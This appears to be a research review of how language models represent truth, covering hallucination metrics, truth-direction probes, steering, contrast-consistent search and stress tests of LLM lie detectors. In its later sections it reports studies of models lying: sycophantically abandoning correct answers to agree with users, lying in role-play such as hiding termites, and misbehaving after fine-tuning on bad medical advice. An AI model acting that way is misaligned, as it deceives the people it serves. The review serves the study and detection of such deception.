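Artificial Analysis reports a model's accuracy and, separately, its "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions it answered wrongly out of all those it answered wrongly or declined. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gives wrong answers to 24 and declines 16. Its accuracy is 60%. Its hallucination rate is also 60%, because it gave wrong answers to 24 of the 40 questions it did not answer correctly. If it had declined all 40, its accuracy would be the same and its hallucination rate would be zero.

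In this example, 24 of the model's 84 answers are wrong, or 29%, but this share is not the hallucination rate. A high hallucination rate is more likely to come from the reward for guessing that Kalai and colleagues describe, and it isn't evidence that a model has absorbed falsehoods from the web.

The remedies differ as well. Removing myths from a corpus would not stop a model from making up birthdays. Training a model to decline when its confidence is low should reduce guessing, but it may not help when the corpus repeats a myth so often that the model gives it high confidence. TruthfulQA can also hide the difference, because it counts evasive answers as truthful.

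### Territorial disputes

When a question has no answer that all sides accept, researchers can still test whether a model's answer changes with the context and whose view it resembles.

In *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, Bryan Li, Samar Haider and Chris Callison-Burch (2024) tested whether language models give the same answers about territorial disputes in different languages. Their dataset, BorderLines, covers 251 disputed territories. They asked models which country each territory belongs to, in the languages of the countries that claim it. For example, China, the Philippines and Vietnam all claim the Spratly Islands, so they asked about the islands in Chinese, Tagalog and Vietnamese. A person who speaks all three languages would probably give the same answer each time, but the models often did not.

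Frequency matching predicts this if each country's claim is more common in text written in its own language, since the language of the question is part of the context. The model then has no single answer to who owns the islands, and asking in another language selects different sources. Averaging over the whole corpus would give a consistent answer but would favour whichever side had written more.

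The experiment doesn't show that this is the cause in every case. Models are weaker in some languages than in others, and a model that only partly understands a question may answer inconsistently without favouring any side. The researchers also found that changes to the prompt could strengthen or weaken the bias, so a model's answer in one language is not a fixed belief. A direct test would have to count the competing claims in each language of a model's corpus and compare them with its answers.

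### What evidence models find convincing

Other disputes are about evidence, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein (2024) built ConflictingQA, a dataset of such questions with real web pages that argued for "yes" or "no". They gave models pages that disagreed, looked at which side the models took, and edited some pages to see which features affected their answers.

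The models relied heavily on a page's relevance to the question and gave little weight to scientific references and a neutral tone, which people consider important. A more relevant page can therefore influence a model's answer more than a page with better evidence.

This seems to conflict with the finding that models learn more from text in a formal style, but in those experiments the model learned the conflicting claims during fine-tuning, while here it read them in the prompt. Style can matter in a prompt too. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, used a model to write false passages in six styles, including news reports, blogs and technical language. Formal, objective passages were the most misleading when a question required a single fact. When a question required combining facts, narrative and subjective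 passages were more misleading. The two studies may also differ in how much the styles varied, because these passages came from a model and Wan and colleagues used web pages.

Peng and colleagues also asked models whether a passage was misinformation. GPT-4o identified 91% of passages with a simple factual error when it knew the relevant fact, and 88% when it didn't. This means models can notice signs of falsehood without knowing the truth. But the score counts only false passages, so a model that called everything misinformation would get 100%. This may be why a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters scored 73% while one with 7 billion scored 14%.

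Both studies matter for truthfulness because many chatbots now read web pages before they answer. A chatbot that gives too much weight to a page that is merely relevant to the question can be less accurate with the page than without it. Neither study directly measures which side of a dispute a model learned from its training text.

### Experts and the public

Where experts and the public disagree, a model that averaged its training text might give the view of whichever group wrote more of it. Few studies test this directly, and the results so far don't show that models' answers consistently match either group's views.

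*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) asked models whether they agreed with a statement and, separately, whether most people would. The two answers differed about 10% of the time. A model's own answer can therefore differ from its estimate of the majority view. We can learn little from the other 90%, because an expert and a member of the public would judge most common-sense statements the same way.

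Scientists often state conclusions in general terms, as in "exercise improves memory", when they have tested only some people. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that psychologists and biomedical researchers judged such statements to apply less widely than laypeople did, while two language models judged them to apply more widely than laypeople did. One possible reason is that training text contains such statements far more often than it explains how cautiously specialists read them. If so, a model could reproduce everything experts write without learning to read it with the same caution.

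*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* tested deference to experts more directly, using impressive-sounding but meaningless New Age statements attributed to either a particle physicist or a spiritual leader. People from 24 countries rated the statements as more credible when they came from the physicist, by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale. Six models answered both as themselves and as one of the human participants. In ten of the twelve conditions, the models rated the spiritual leader as more credible, and in the other two there was almost no difference.

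When the researcher replaced the New Age vocabulary with physics terms such as "entropy", leaving the statements just as meaningless, the models favoured the physicist in ten of the twelve conditions. Their responses seem to have depended on whether a statement was typical of its speaker, which a system trained to predict text would be good at judging. The models did not favour scientists in general, as people did, and their responses did not reflect the fact that a physicist has no special authority on meaningless statements. However, there were only two statements of each kind, so the exact wording could have strongly influenced the results.

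When the same models answered as themselves, their average confidence ratings were 5.5 to 6.1 out of seven for scientific beliefs but 2.1 to 3.4 for religious ones. The people who had supplied the beliefs gave average ratings of 5.9 and 5.4 respectively. These people were believers rather than a sample of the public, so a gap on religion is unsurprising, but it does show that the models had not simply adopted the confidence with which believers write. When the researcher told the models to answer as particular participants, their confidence in religious beliefs rose to between 5.1 and 5.5, close to the human average. The models could therefore express either view, depending on the prompt. Since all six were post-trained, the answers they gave as themselves may reflect their developers' choices as much as the balance of opinion in their training text.

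## Truth directions in activations: how they are found and why they form

When a model repeats a myth, researchers cannot tell from its answer alone whether it has not learned the truth or whether the context makes the myth likely. They therefore also check whether its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, differ between true and false statements.

### Activations and probes

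Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers. It first turns every token into a list of 4,096 numbers. Each layer then updates each token's list by adding numbers computed from that list and the lists of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into probabilities for the next token. We can picture the list at any stage as a point, or vector, in a space with 4,096 dimensions.

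To look for a truth direction, researchers feed a model statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." and record the vector at the full stop, because only the last token can draw on the whole sentence. They then train a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the statement as true if the total exceeds a threshold. The weights define a direction in the vector space, which is a truth direction if true statements lie further along it than false ones.

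Because a probe has thousands of weights, it might find a pattern that the model did not learn. Bao, Zhang and colleagues checked this with statements about animals in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025). They measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On new statements, four kinds of probe reached 1.0 with Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.50 to 0.58 when the researchers replaced the model's weights with random ones. The pattern therefore comes from the model's training.

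### A probe in two dimensions

The simplest way to find a truth direction is to average the vectors of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and take the difference. Suppose each vector has only two numbers. Truth adds 2 to the first number and falsehood subtracts 2 from it. Sentence length also matters, subtracting 3 from both numbers for short sentences and adding 3 to both for long ones.

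| Length | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| Short | (−1, −3) | (−5, −3) |
| Medium | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| Long | (5, 3) | (1, 3) |

The true statements average (2, 0) and the false ones (−2, 0), so the difference of means is (4, 0). This probe uses only the first number and, with a threshold halfway between the averages, classifies a statement as true if that number is positive. It classifies four of the six correctly but misclassifies the short true statement as false and the long false one as true.

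Logistic regression instead adjusts the weights until the probe's probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Here it would learn to subtract the second number from the first, which gives 2 for every true statement and −2 for every false one, so it classifies all six correctly.

However, the better classifier can be a worse guide to how the model encodes truth, as Marks and Tegmark (2023) point out with a similar example in *The Geometry of Truth*. Adding (4, 0) to the vector of any false statement gives the vector of the true statement of the same length. Adding (2, −2) to the medium false statement makes it look true along the logistic-regression direction, but the result, (0, −2), is the vector of a shorter true statement.

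On real activations, the difference in accuracy is often small. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that logistic regression was among the most accurate of four probe types and that the difference of means did reasonably well. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found that, in a small Qwen model, a single direction computed without training a classifier had an AUC of 0.938, compared with 0.989 for a full linear probe.

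### Finding a direction without labels

Both methods need labelled statements, so somebody must already know which ones are true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. It turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one with the answer "Yes" and one with "No", exactly one of which is true.

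The two texts also differ in their last word. To remove that difference, the method subtracts the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" text and the average "No" vector from every "No" text. A linear probe then gives the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true. Training minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all the questions:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

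The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving every text a probability of 0.5, so the confidence loss pushes one of the two towards zero. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a total loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Giving both texts a probability of 0 removes the confidence loss but raises the consistency loss to 1.

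Across five models and ten datasets, the method was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and logistic regression trained on labels reached 83.7%. The losses don't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported the accuracy of whichever reading scored higher. Most of the datasets concern the content of a passage, such as whether a review is positive, rather than facts about the world.

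In one of their tests, they put wrongly answered questions before each new question, which should lead a good imitator to continue with wrong answers. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. Contrast-consistent search on the same model's activations scored 82.1% without the wrong answers and 83.8% with them, so the activations still separated right answers from wrong ones even though the output had become less accurate.

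### Probable text and negated statements

A probe might detect how probable a statement is as text rather than whether it is true. Marks and Tegmark tested this in three sizes of Llama 2. For plain statements about which country a city is in, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that the largest model gave the text. For negated statements, the correlation was −0.63. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. Probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance on datasets like the negated one, so the truth probes must use other information.

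Negation also caused trouble for the truth probes. In some layers, the direction that separated plain statements was at roughly a right angle to the one that separated negated statements, so a probe trained only on plain statements could fail on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this with two directions. They approximate a statement's vector as

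$$\mathbf{a} = \boldsymbol{\mu} + \tau\,\mathbf{t}_G + \tau p\,\mathbf{t}_P,$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average for the topic, $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction $\mathbf{t}_G$ always points towards truth, while $\mathbf{t}_P$ points towards truth in plain statements and towards falsehood in negated ones.

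A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction $\mathbf{t}_G + \mathbf{t}_P$. If $\mathbf{t}_G$ and $\mathbf{t}_P$ are at right angles, a true negated statement scores $|\mathbf{t}_G|^2 - |\mathbf{t}_P|^2$ on this probe, and a false one scores the negative of that. The probe therefore cannot separate true from false negated statements if the two directions are equally long, and it scores the false ones higher if $\mathbf{t}_P$ is longer.

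Training on both kinds of statement isolates $\mathbf{t}_G$. Bürger and colleagues used it to build a classifier for Llama 3 8B that was 94% accurate on new topics, about the same as logistic regression. They also tested the classifier on replies from role-playing scenarios, such as one in which the model plays an estate agent with a reason to hide termites. It correctly classified replies as lies or truthful 95% of the time, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

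Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the dominant direction in Llama 3.1 8B depends on the layer. At layer 7, $\mathbf{t}_P$ explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and $\mathbf{t}_G$ about 10%, and a probe trained on plain statements labelled almost all negated ones backwards. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied in Llama 3, each direction explained about a third. In later layers $\mathbf{t}_G$ dominated, so the pair of directions seems to reflect a stage of the computation.

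How well probes generalize also depends on the model. In Llama 2 7B, Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on plain statements failed on negated ones for all six topics they tried. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, the same kinds of probe beat chance on all six.

### Steering a model along a truth direction

A probe can show that activations contain information about truth, but not that the model uses it. Researchers test for use by adding a truth direction to the activations and checking whether the output changes. Marks and Tegmark did this while Llama 2 13B classified Spanish translations as true or false, using directions learned from statements about cities. For false translations, adding the difference-of-means direction closed 85% of the gap between the model's usual response and its response to true ones. The logistic-regression direction closed only 33%, although the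 two probes were about equally accurate on translations. A direction learned from probable and improbable text closed 70% of the gap even though it was a poor classifier, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why.

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used steering to make answers to TruthfulQA more truthful. They steered attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens. They fed the model each question with its listed true and false answers, and trained a probe on every head. They kept the heads with the most accurate probes (48 in LLaMA 7B) and computed the difference of means for each head. As the model wrote an answer, they shifted the output of those heads by a fixed number of standard deviations in the true direction at every token.

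With Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, the score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. This score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models graded the answers.

Stronger steering also produced more replies of "I have no comment". In Vicuna, another fine-tuned LLaMA, truthful answers rose from 56% to 89%, but informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%, judging by the combined scores. The models also became worse at predicting ordinary web text, with Alpaca's loss rising from 2.56 to 2.92. Some of that increase could come from suppressing falsehoods that appear in web text, but general damage to the model would also raise the loss.

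The best probe in LLaMA 7B was 83.3% accurate, and Li and colleagues report that probe accuracy was 40 percentage points higher than the accuracy of the model's own answers. They take this as evidence that the model has information it does not express. The comparison favors the probe, because it only has to classify finished answers as true or false. It can also use cues such as negation, which the answers in TruthfulQA are known to contain.

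When Li and colleagues used only 5% of the TruthfulQA questions to find the directions, steering raised LLaMA 7B's score from 30.5% to 43.5%. Putting example answers in the prompt instead raised it to 49.5%. Steering raised the model's multiple-choice accuracy only from 25.7% to 25.9%. But directions learned from TruthfulQA improved accuracy on three other tests by 1.5 to 4.7 points, so they probably capture more than cues specific to TruthfulQA.

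Later work suggests that no single direction controls truthfulness. *From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) found five perpendicular directions in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Removing any of the tested mixtures of these directions made the model answer "No" to true statements. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that steering a model along domain-specific directions raised its confidence in correct answers, while steering along a more general truth direction slightly worsened its performance.

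### Why predicting text could produce a truth direction

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, by Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues, proposes a reason why a model trained only to predict text would separate true statements from false ones. True statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so the truth of one statement helps the model predict the next. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to claim that the Earth is flat. The persona hypothesis is similar, but it relies on features that truthful authors share, such as style, rather than on the truth of the statements themselves.

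They checked this on 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled each event as certain, uncertain or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events with a definite label were certainly false. If these were spread at random, two events from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time, but both were false 0.09% of the time, about twice as often.

This evidence is indirect because the labels record how an article presents an event. A flood that a dam prevented is labeled certainly false, and an accurate article can mention several events that did not happen. The check therefore shows that events that articles say did not happen cluster, but it doesn't show that false claims do.

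### A corpus of four-token texts

To test whether such clustering is enough to produce a truth direction, Ravfogel and colleagues built a corpus in which every text has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. One text might pair France's capital with Paris and then Churchill's nationality with British. With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random. The two subjects are unrelated, so the first pair helps predict the last token only by showing whether the text is truthful.

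That is a single bit of information. When there are many possible attributes, a model that tracks it lowers its average loss on the last token by

$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. The gain is 1 bit if half of the texts are true and 0.08 bits if 99% are.

When the first subject-attribute pair is false, the model predicts best by spreading its probability evenly across the possible attributes, so the attribute it has memorised for the second subject gets almost none. Marking statements as false can therefore help a model predict text, even while training rewards it for reproducing those statements.

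### How a one-layer model computes the truth bit

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer can do this. The layer retrieves the attribute it has memorised for the first subject and subtracts the attribute that appeared. The two cancel if they match and otherwise leave a remainder that points in a different direction for each pair.

Layer normalization, a standard step in transformers, then divides each vector by its length. Suppose every vector contains the same fixed component of size 1, and a mismatch adds a remainder of size 2 at a right angle to it. After normalization, the fixed component is still 1 for true pairs but $1/\sqrt{5}$, about 0.45, for false ones, so a linear probe can separate them. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalization, no linear probe can separate them in their simplified model. Normalization also sharpens the model's prediction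 after a true pair and flattens it after a false one.

They then trained all the weights of a one-layer model on a corpus with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and 99% true texts. Within 1,000 batches, the model had memorised the correct attributes and predicted them in both true and false texts. A truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts. At about the same time, the model began to give the correct attribute less probability in false texts. The direction emerged later when false texts were rarer, and it did not emerge when there were none.

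Small transformers trained on English sentences about real facts went through the same phases. But Ravfogel and colleagues had arranged those sentences in pairs, with both sentences true or both false, so they assumed the clustering and did not test for it.

### Tests on pretrained models

If the hypothesis is right, false sentences in a prompt should make a web-trained model less likely to give a correct answer. Ravfogel and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on statements about which language a person speaks. The correct language was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. A linear probe also separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. When the researchers added the difference of means to the activations at one layer, the correct answer tended to become more probable, even after false sentences.

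They also examined saved versions of Pythia 6.9B from different points in training. For each version, they measured how many facts it completed correctly, how much more uncertain it was after false sentences than after true ones, and how well a probe could tell the two contexts apart.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Added uncertainty (entropy) | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.467 |
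| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.329 | 0.759 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.799 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.831 |

Memorisation rose fastest at first and the truth signal grew more slowly. This partly resembles the toy model, but the phases overlapped and nothing appeared abruptly. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no evidence that layer normalisation creates the signal in Pythia. The signal builds up gradually over many layers, so a large model may compute it differently.

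The clustering of true statements can explain why a model would benefit from encoding truth, but the encoding may be linear for more general reasons. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes an argument that next-token prediction and the usual training algorithm naturally produce linear representations of many concepts. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) derives how such directions form in simple networks and finds that they become more consistent as networks get deeper.

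### "True" as the most frequent answer

In the four-token corpus, the correct attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject, as Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge. The model has no other way to identify it. Because the errors are random, the correct attribute would remain the most frequent even if 90% of the texts were false.

An error repeated in most texts would reverse the truth direction's labels. If most texts said that people use 10% of their brains, the model would memorise that answer, and the correct one would produce the mismatch and be marked as false. The tests on Llama and Pythia don't rule this out, because they used simple facts whose correct answer is probably also the most common one on the web.

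## What truth directions track: truth, majority belief or something else

Researchers usually train truth probes on statements that are both true and widely accepted, such as "The city of Paris is in France". A probe that tracks truth and one that tracks majority belief would give different results only on statements that most people get wrong.

| Statement | Label from a probe that tracks truth | Label from a probe that tracks majority belief |
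|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | True |
| Paris is in Ecuador | False | False |
| People use only 10% of their brains | False | True |
| People use practically all of their brains | True | False |

A clean test would train a probe on statements like those about Paris and then apply it to many statements like those about the brain. The researchers would need to know how often each answer appears in the model's training corpus, and to label the statements using better evidence than what most of the corpus says. No study seems to have met all these conditions.

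TruthfulQA has two drawbacks as a source of test statements. Li, Patel and colleagues trained their probes on other answers from it, and we don't know how often each myth appears in the model's training corpus.

The closest test so far uses beliefs that people have since abandoned. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) collected false statements that historical figures would have accepted, such as Charles Darwin's likely belief that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light waves. They compared these with false statements on the same topics that the same people would have rejected. In Llama 3.3 70B, the direction that separated the two groups was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (a cosine of −0.003, where 0 is perpendicular). So the truth direction does not simply track what many people once asserted. But most modern text that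 mentions the aether probably treats it as a discarded theory, so this test does not separate truth from today's majority belief.

### The objection from negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, raised the broader worry that a probe can learn any feature that happens to accompany truth in its training data. They rebuilt an earlier probe, a small neural network, on the activations of LLaMA 30B. After training on other topics, it classified 81% to 83% of scientific statements correctly, depending on the layer. It did worse than guessing on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", classifying only 37% to 41% correctly. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised this to between 53% and 60%.

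Later work answers much of this objection. Bürger and colleagues use two directions to explain why probes trained on plain statements fail on negated ones. Bao and colleagues found that probes on a more capable model handled negation better, but they concede that their probes may measure something other than truth.

A probe that handles negation correctly could be tracking either truth or majority belief. If most people think that we use only 10% of our brains, a probe that tracks majority belief should label "People use only 10% of their brains" as true and "People do not use only 10% of their brains" as false. Both labels would be wrong, but they would be consistent with each other.

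*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) leaves open the possibility that language models have beliefs. A system trained only to predict text might track truth because doing so helps it predict, just as evolution selected for reproductive success and produced people who track the truth in some domains. The paper proposes four criteria for calling a representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Roughly, the representation should be right about the things we would expect the model to get right, fit together logically, work the same way across topics, and influence what the model writes.

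Meeting these criteria takes much more than a high score on labelled statements. Still, a representation of majority belief could largely meet them, because majority belief is accurate about most simple facts, mostly coherent, available on many topics and useful for predicting text.

### Unsupervised probes and Alice's opinion

Contrast-consistent search, the method that Burns and colleagues introduced, seems to avoid the problem because it uses no labels. It looks for a feature that gives "Yes" and "No" answers to the same question probabilities that add up to 1. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this requirement is far too weak. Take any yes-or-no feature $h$ of a question, such as whether it mentions France, and set $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$. Then

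$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[h - (1 - (1-h))\big]^2 = 0, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min(h,\,1-h)^2 = 0.$$

The probe reaches the lowest possible loss, although it has nothing to do with truth. The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that they can be linear.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested the method on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They asked it whether movie reviews were positive, and added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Contrast-consistent search and two standard unsupervised methods then classified the reviews no better than chance. The standard methods separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts instead. Many of the probes from contrast-consistent search did too, and whether a probe did so depended only on its random starting weights.

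No real dataset has bananas in half of its questions, so another experiment used a more natural prompt. It introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. All three methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a further experiment, the example answers showed Alice misclassifying texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt did not include her answer for the next text, but when that text was about a company, almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search predicted her answer. The two standard methods mostly gave the correct topic.

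This may not be a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when the prompt states her opinion, the probe may only be detecting whether the word "positive" appears twice.

One response is to use labels. Ordinary logistic regression, which is trained on labels, worked well in all of these experiments, including the banana and Alice ones. But people have to supply the labels, and when they share the majority's mistake, their labels will repeat it.

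Burns has also suggested that a model probably contains only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and work out which one is the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues doubt there would be so few. Representing what different political groups, cultures and superstitious people believe helps a model predict web text, and each set of beliefs would be about as consistent as knowledge. The average writer's beliefs would be especially useful to represent.

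Farquhar and colleagues also ran the unsupervised methods on TruthfulQA. Accuracy was poor with a plain prompt, but improved when the prompt told the model to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths. They argue that such an instruction shouldn't affect a method that detects knowledge. The instruction could also have changed what the model computed, in which case the activations held less information about the truth without it.

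### Five types of truth and two types of lie

A direction that represents truth in general should work for more than geography. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested five types of statement on Llama 3.3 70B:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water at sea level
- logical, such as what follows if A implies B and B implies C
- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
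- ethical, such as telling a jury the correct information

Probes trained on any one type transferred well to the others. The fictional statements are true only of a story, yet a probe trained on facts about the world also tends to rank statements that fit *The Lord of the Rings* above statements that contradict it. The shared direction therefore can't represent only how the world is. It could represent agreement with whichever texts are relevant, which is what predicting text requires. A myth would then count as true if the relevant texts repeated it. The experiment did not test this explanation.

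The same probes almost completely failed to detect sycophantic lying. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with a biography in which the user claimed expertise and stated an answer. They counted it as a lie when the model dropped its original answer to agree with the user, and compared these cases with ones in which the model kept its answer.

The AUC was about 0.55, barely better than guessing. Probes did equally badly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a false statement followed the instruction and a true one broke it. A probe trained on this kind of lie had an AUC of about 0.28 on the ordinary types of truth, so it usually ranked false statements above true ones.

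A single probe trained on all the domains together did about as well in each domain as a probe trained only for that domain. A general direction therefore exists, even though training on one domain doesn't find it, and the researchers conclude that models have truth directions of every degree of generality. But the joint probe had seen examples of each kind of lie, so its success doesn't show that it would detect a new kind.

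The general direction also worked poorly for changing what a model says. The researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the log probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type. Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, equivalent to a rise of about 5% and a fall of about 7% in the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's. The general direction may do harm because it mixes factual truth with agreement with the user.

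For truthfulness, it matters more which questions the steering affected. It had the most effect where the model was already confident in the right answer and the least where the model initially favoured the wrong one, so it mostly strengthened correct answers and rarely replaced wrong ones.

### Following instructions or telling the truth

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, offer an explanation for some of these failures. In most training data for probes, the true answer is also the one that follows instructions. They separated the two with questions such as "What is 7 + 6?", asking for the answer in square brackets and comparing "(13)" with "[11]". Nearly every earlier probe ranked the wrong answer in the right brackets higher.

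They also had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a party member from George Orwell's *1984*. In one test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could get everything right by detecting the character's prompt. In a harder test, the true and false answers both followed the character's prompt. These are the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

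| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Same character's prompt | Brackets test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, placed in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Paired truthful and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data included questions where the prompt demanded the wrong answer, so the answer that followed instructions was not always the correct one. This one change to the data was enough to make a linear probe track what the assistant would normally say, even while the model was role-playing a flat-earther.

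However, the assistant's usual answer is not necessarily true. The researchers discarded every question that the assistant got wrong, so its usual answer always matched the facts and, presumably, the view of most modern sources. There may be other confounds too. In Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on the brackets test and two similar ones, but its AUC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

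Sturgeon and colleagues found a similar gap between what models say in character and how they represent those statements. On their probe's scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Fine-tuning Llama to speak as a historical figure raised the score of that figure's false beliefs by only 0.05. When a user challenged these beliefs, the model defended them 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements that people of the period also accepted. The probe therefore predicted which statements the model would defend better than the model's own assertions did.

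Another kind of training, fine-tuning Llama on bad medical advice, moved the probe's scores much further. This training makes models misbehave on unrelated subjects, and it raised the scores of false statements that denied or praised historical atrocities by 0.28. The historical facts had not changed, so the probe measures a property of the model that can move away from the truth.

### Layers, tasks and instructions

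The choice of layer, task and prompt also affects which direction a probe finds. Poulis and colleagues trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on nine kinds of statement. The probes could separate true from false statements about a city's location in the early layers, but could separate correct from incorrect arithmetic only in much later ones. This makes sense if the model can recall a city's country but must calculate a sum. A study of one layer can therefore miss a truth direction that appears in another.

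Probes did much worse on tasks with several steps. A probe trained to detect whether exactly two cities from a list of two are in France had an AUC of only 0.57 on similar statements about lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained the information, but in a different direction. Arithmetic probes also lost accuracy quickly after the first operation.

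Even asking "Is the following correct?" before a statement changed the truth direction. For simple facts, the directions with and without this question were almost at right angles in the early and middle layers. Depending on the layer, a probe trained without the question could fail badly on statements that included it. In other cases, an instruction like this helped. At layer 25, a probe trained on equations with two operations transferred only weakly to simple facts without an instruction, but its average AUC was 0.96 with one.

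One of these results counts against the simplest version of the majority explanation. A probe trained on single-step equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUC of 0.96 on statements about cities, without any instruction. Many of the equations must be rare in any corpus, so the probe can't depend only on how often people have written a statement. It may depend on whether the statement matches the answer that the model retrieves or calculates, though a retrieved answer could be a popular myth.

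### True, false or neither

Most probes have only two labels, so they classify every statement as true or false, even if the model has learned nothing about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, add a third label. They write $K$ for everything a model learned in training, and count a statement $\phi$ as true for the model when $P(\phi \mid K)$ is above a threshold, false when $P(\neg\phi \mid K)$ is above a threshold, and neither when both probabilities are below their thresholds.

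The researchers tested 16 open models on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. They used made-up names to write statements that were neither true nor false, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified these as one or the other, even when allowed to abstain. Probes trained on all three classes did much better. The most reliable probe, which examines every token instead of just the last, also transferred best to new subjects.

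The directions for "true" and "false" in these probes were not exact opposites, so a low truth score does not always mean the model represents a statement as false. This is a problem for studies that use a single direction to look for myths that the model represents as false. A myth could also score low because the model has learned conflicting things about it, or because it has learned little about the subject.

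Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested "neither" only with invented names. The same probe might not put disputed claims in that class, because a disputed claim may have thousands of pages on each side, while nobody can have written much about an invented name like Staakess. Under their definition, a perfect probe would measure how strongly the model supports a statement based on what it had learned, so a myth that the model had absorbed would count as true.

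### Do models know more than they say?

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025), Orgad and colleagues claimed that a model's activations can contain correct answers that the model doesn't give. If so, its output understates what it learned from the corpus. They had models answer the same question many times and used a probe to choose among the answers. In some cases the probe chose a correct answer even though the model usually gave a wrong one.

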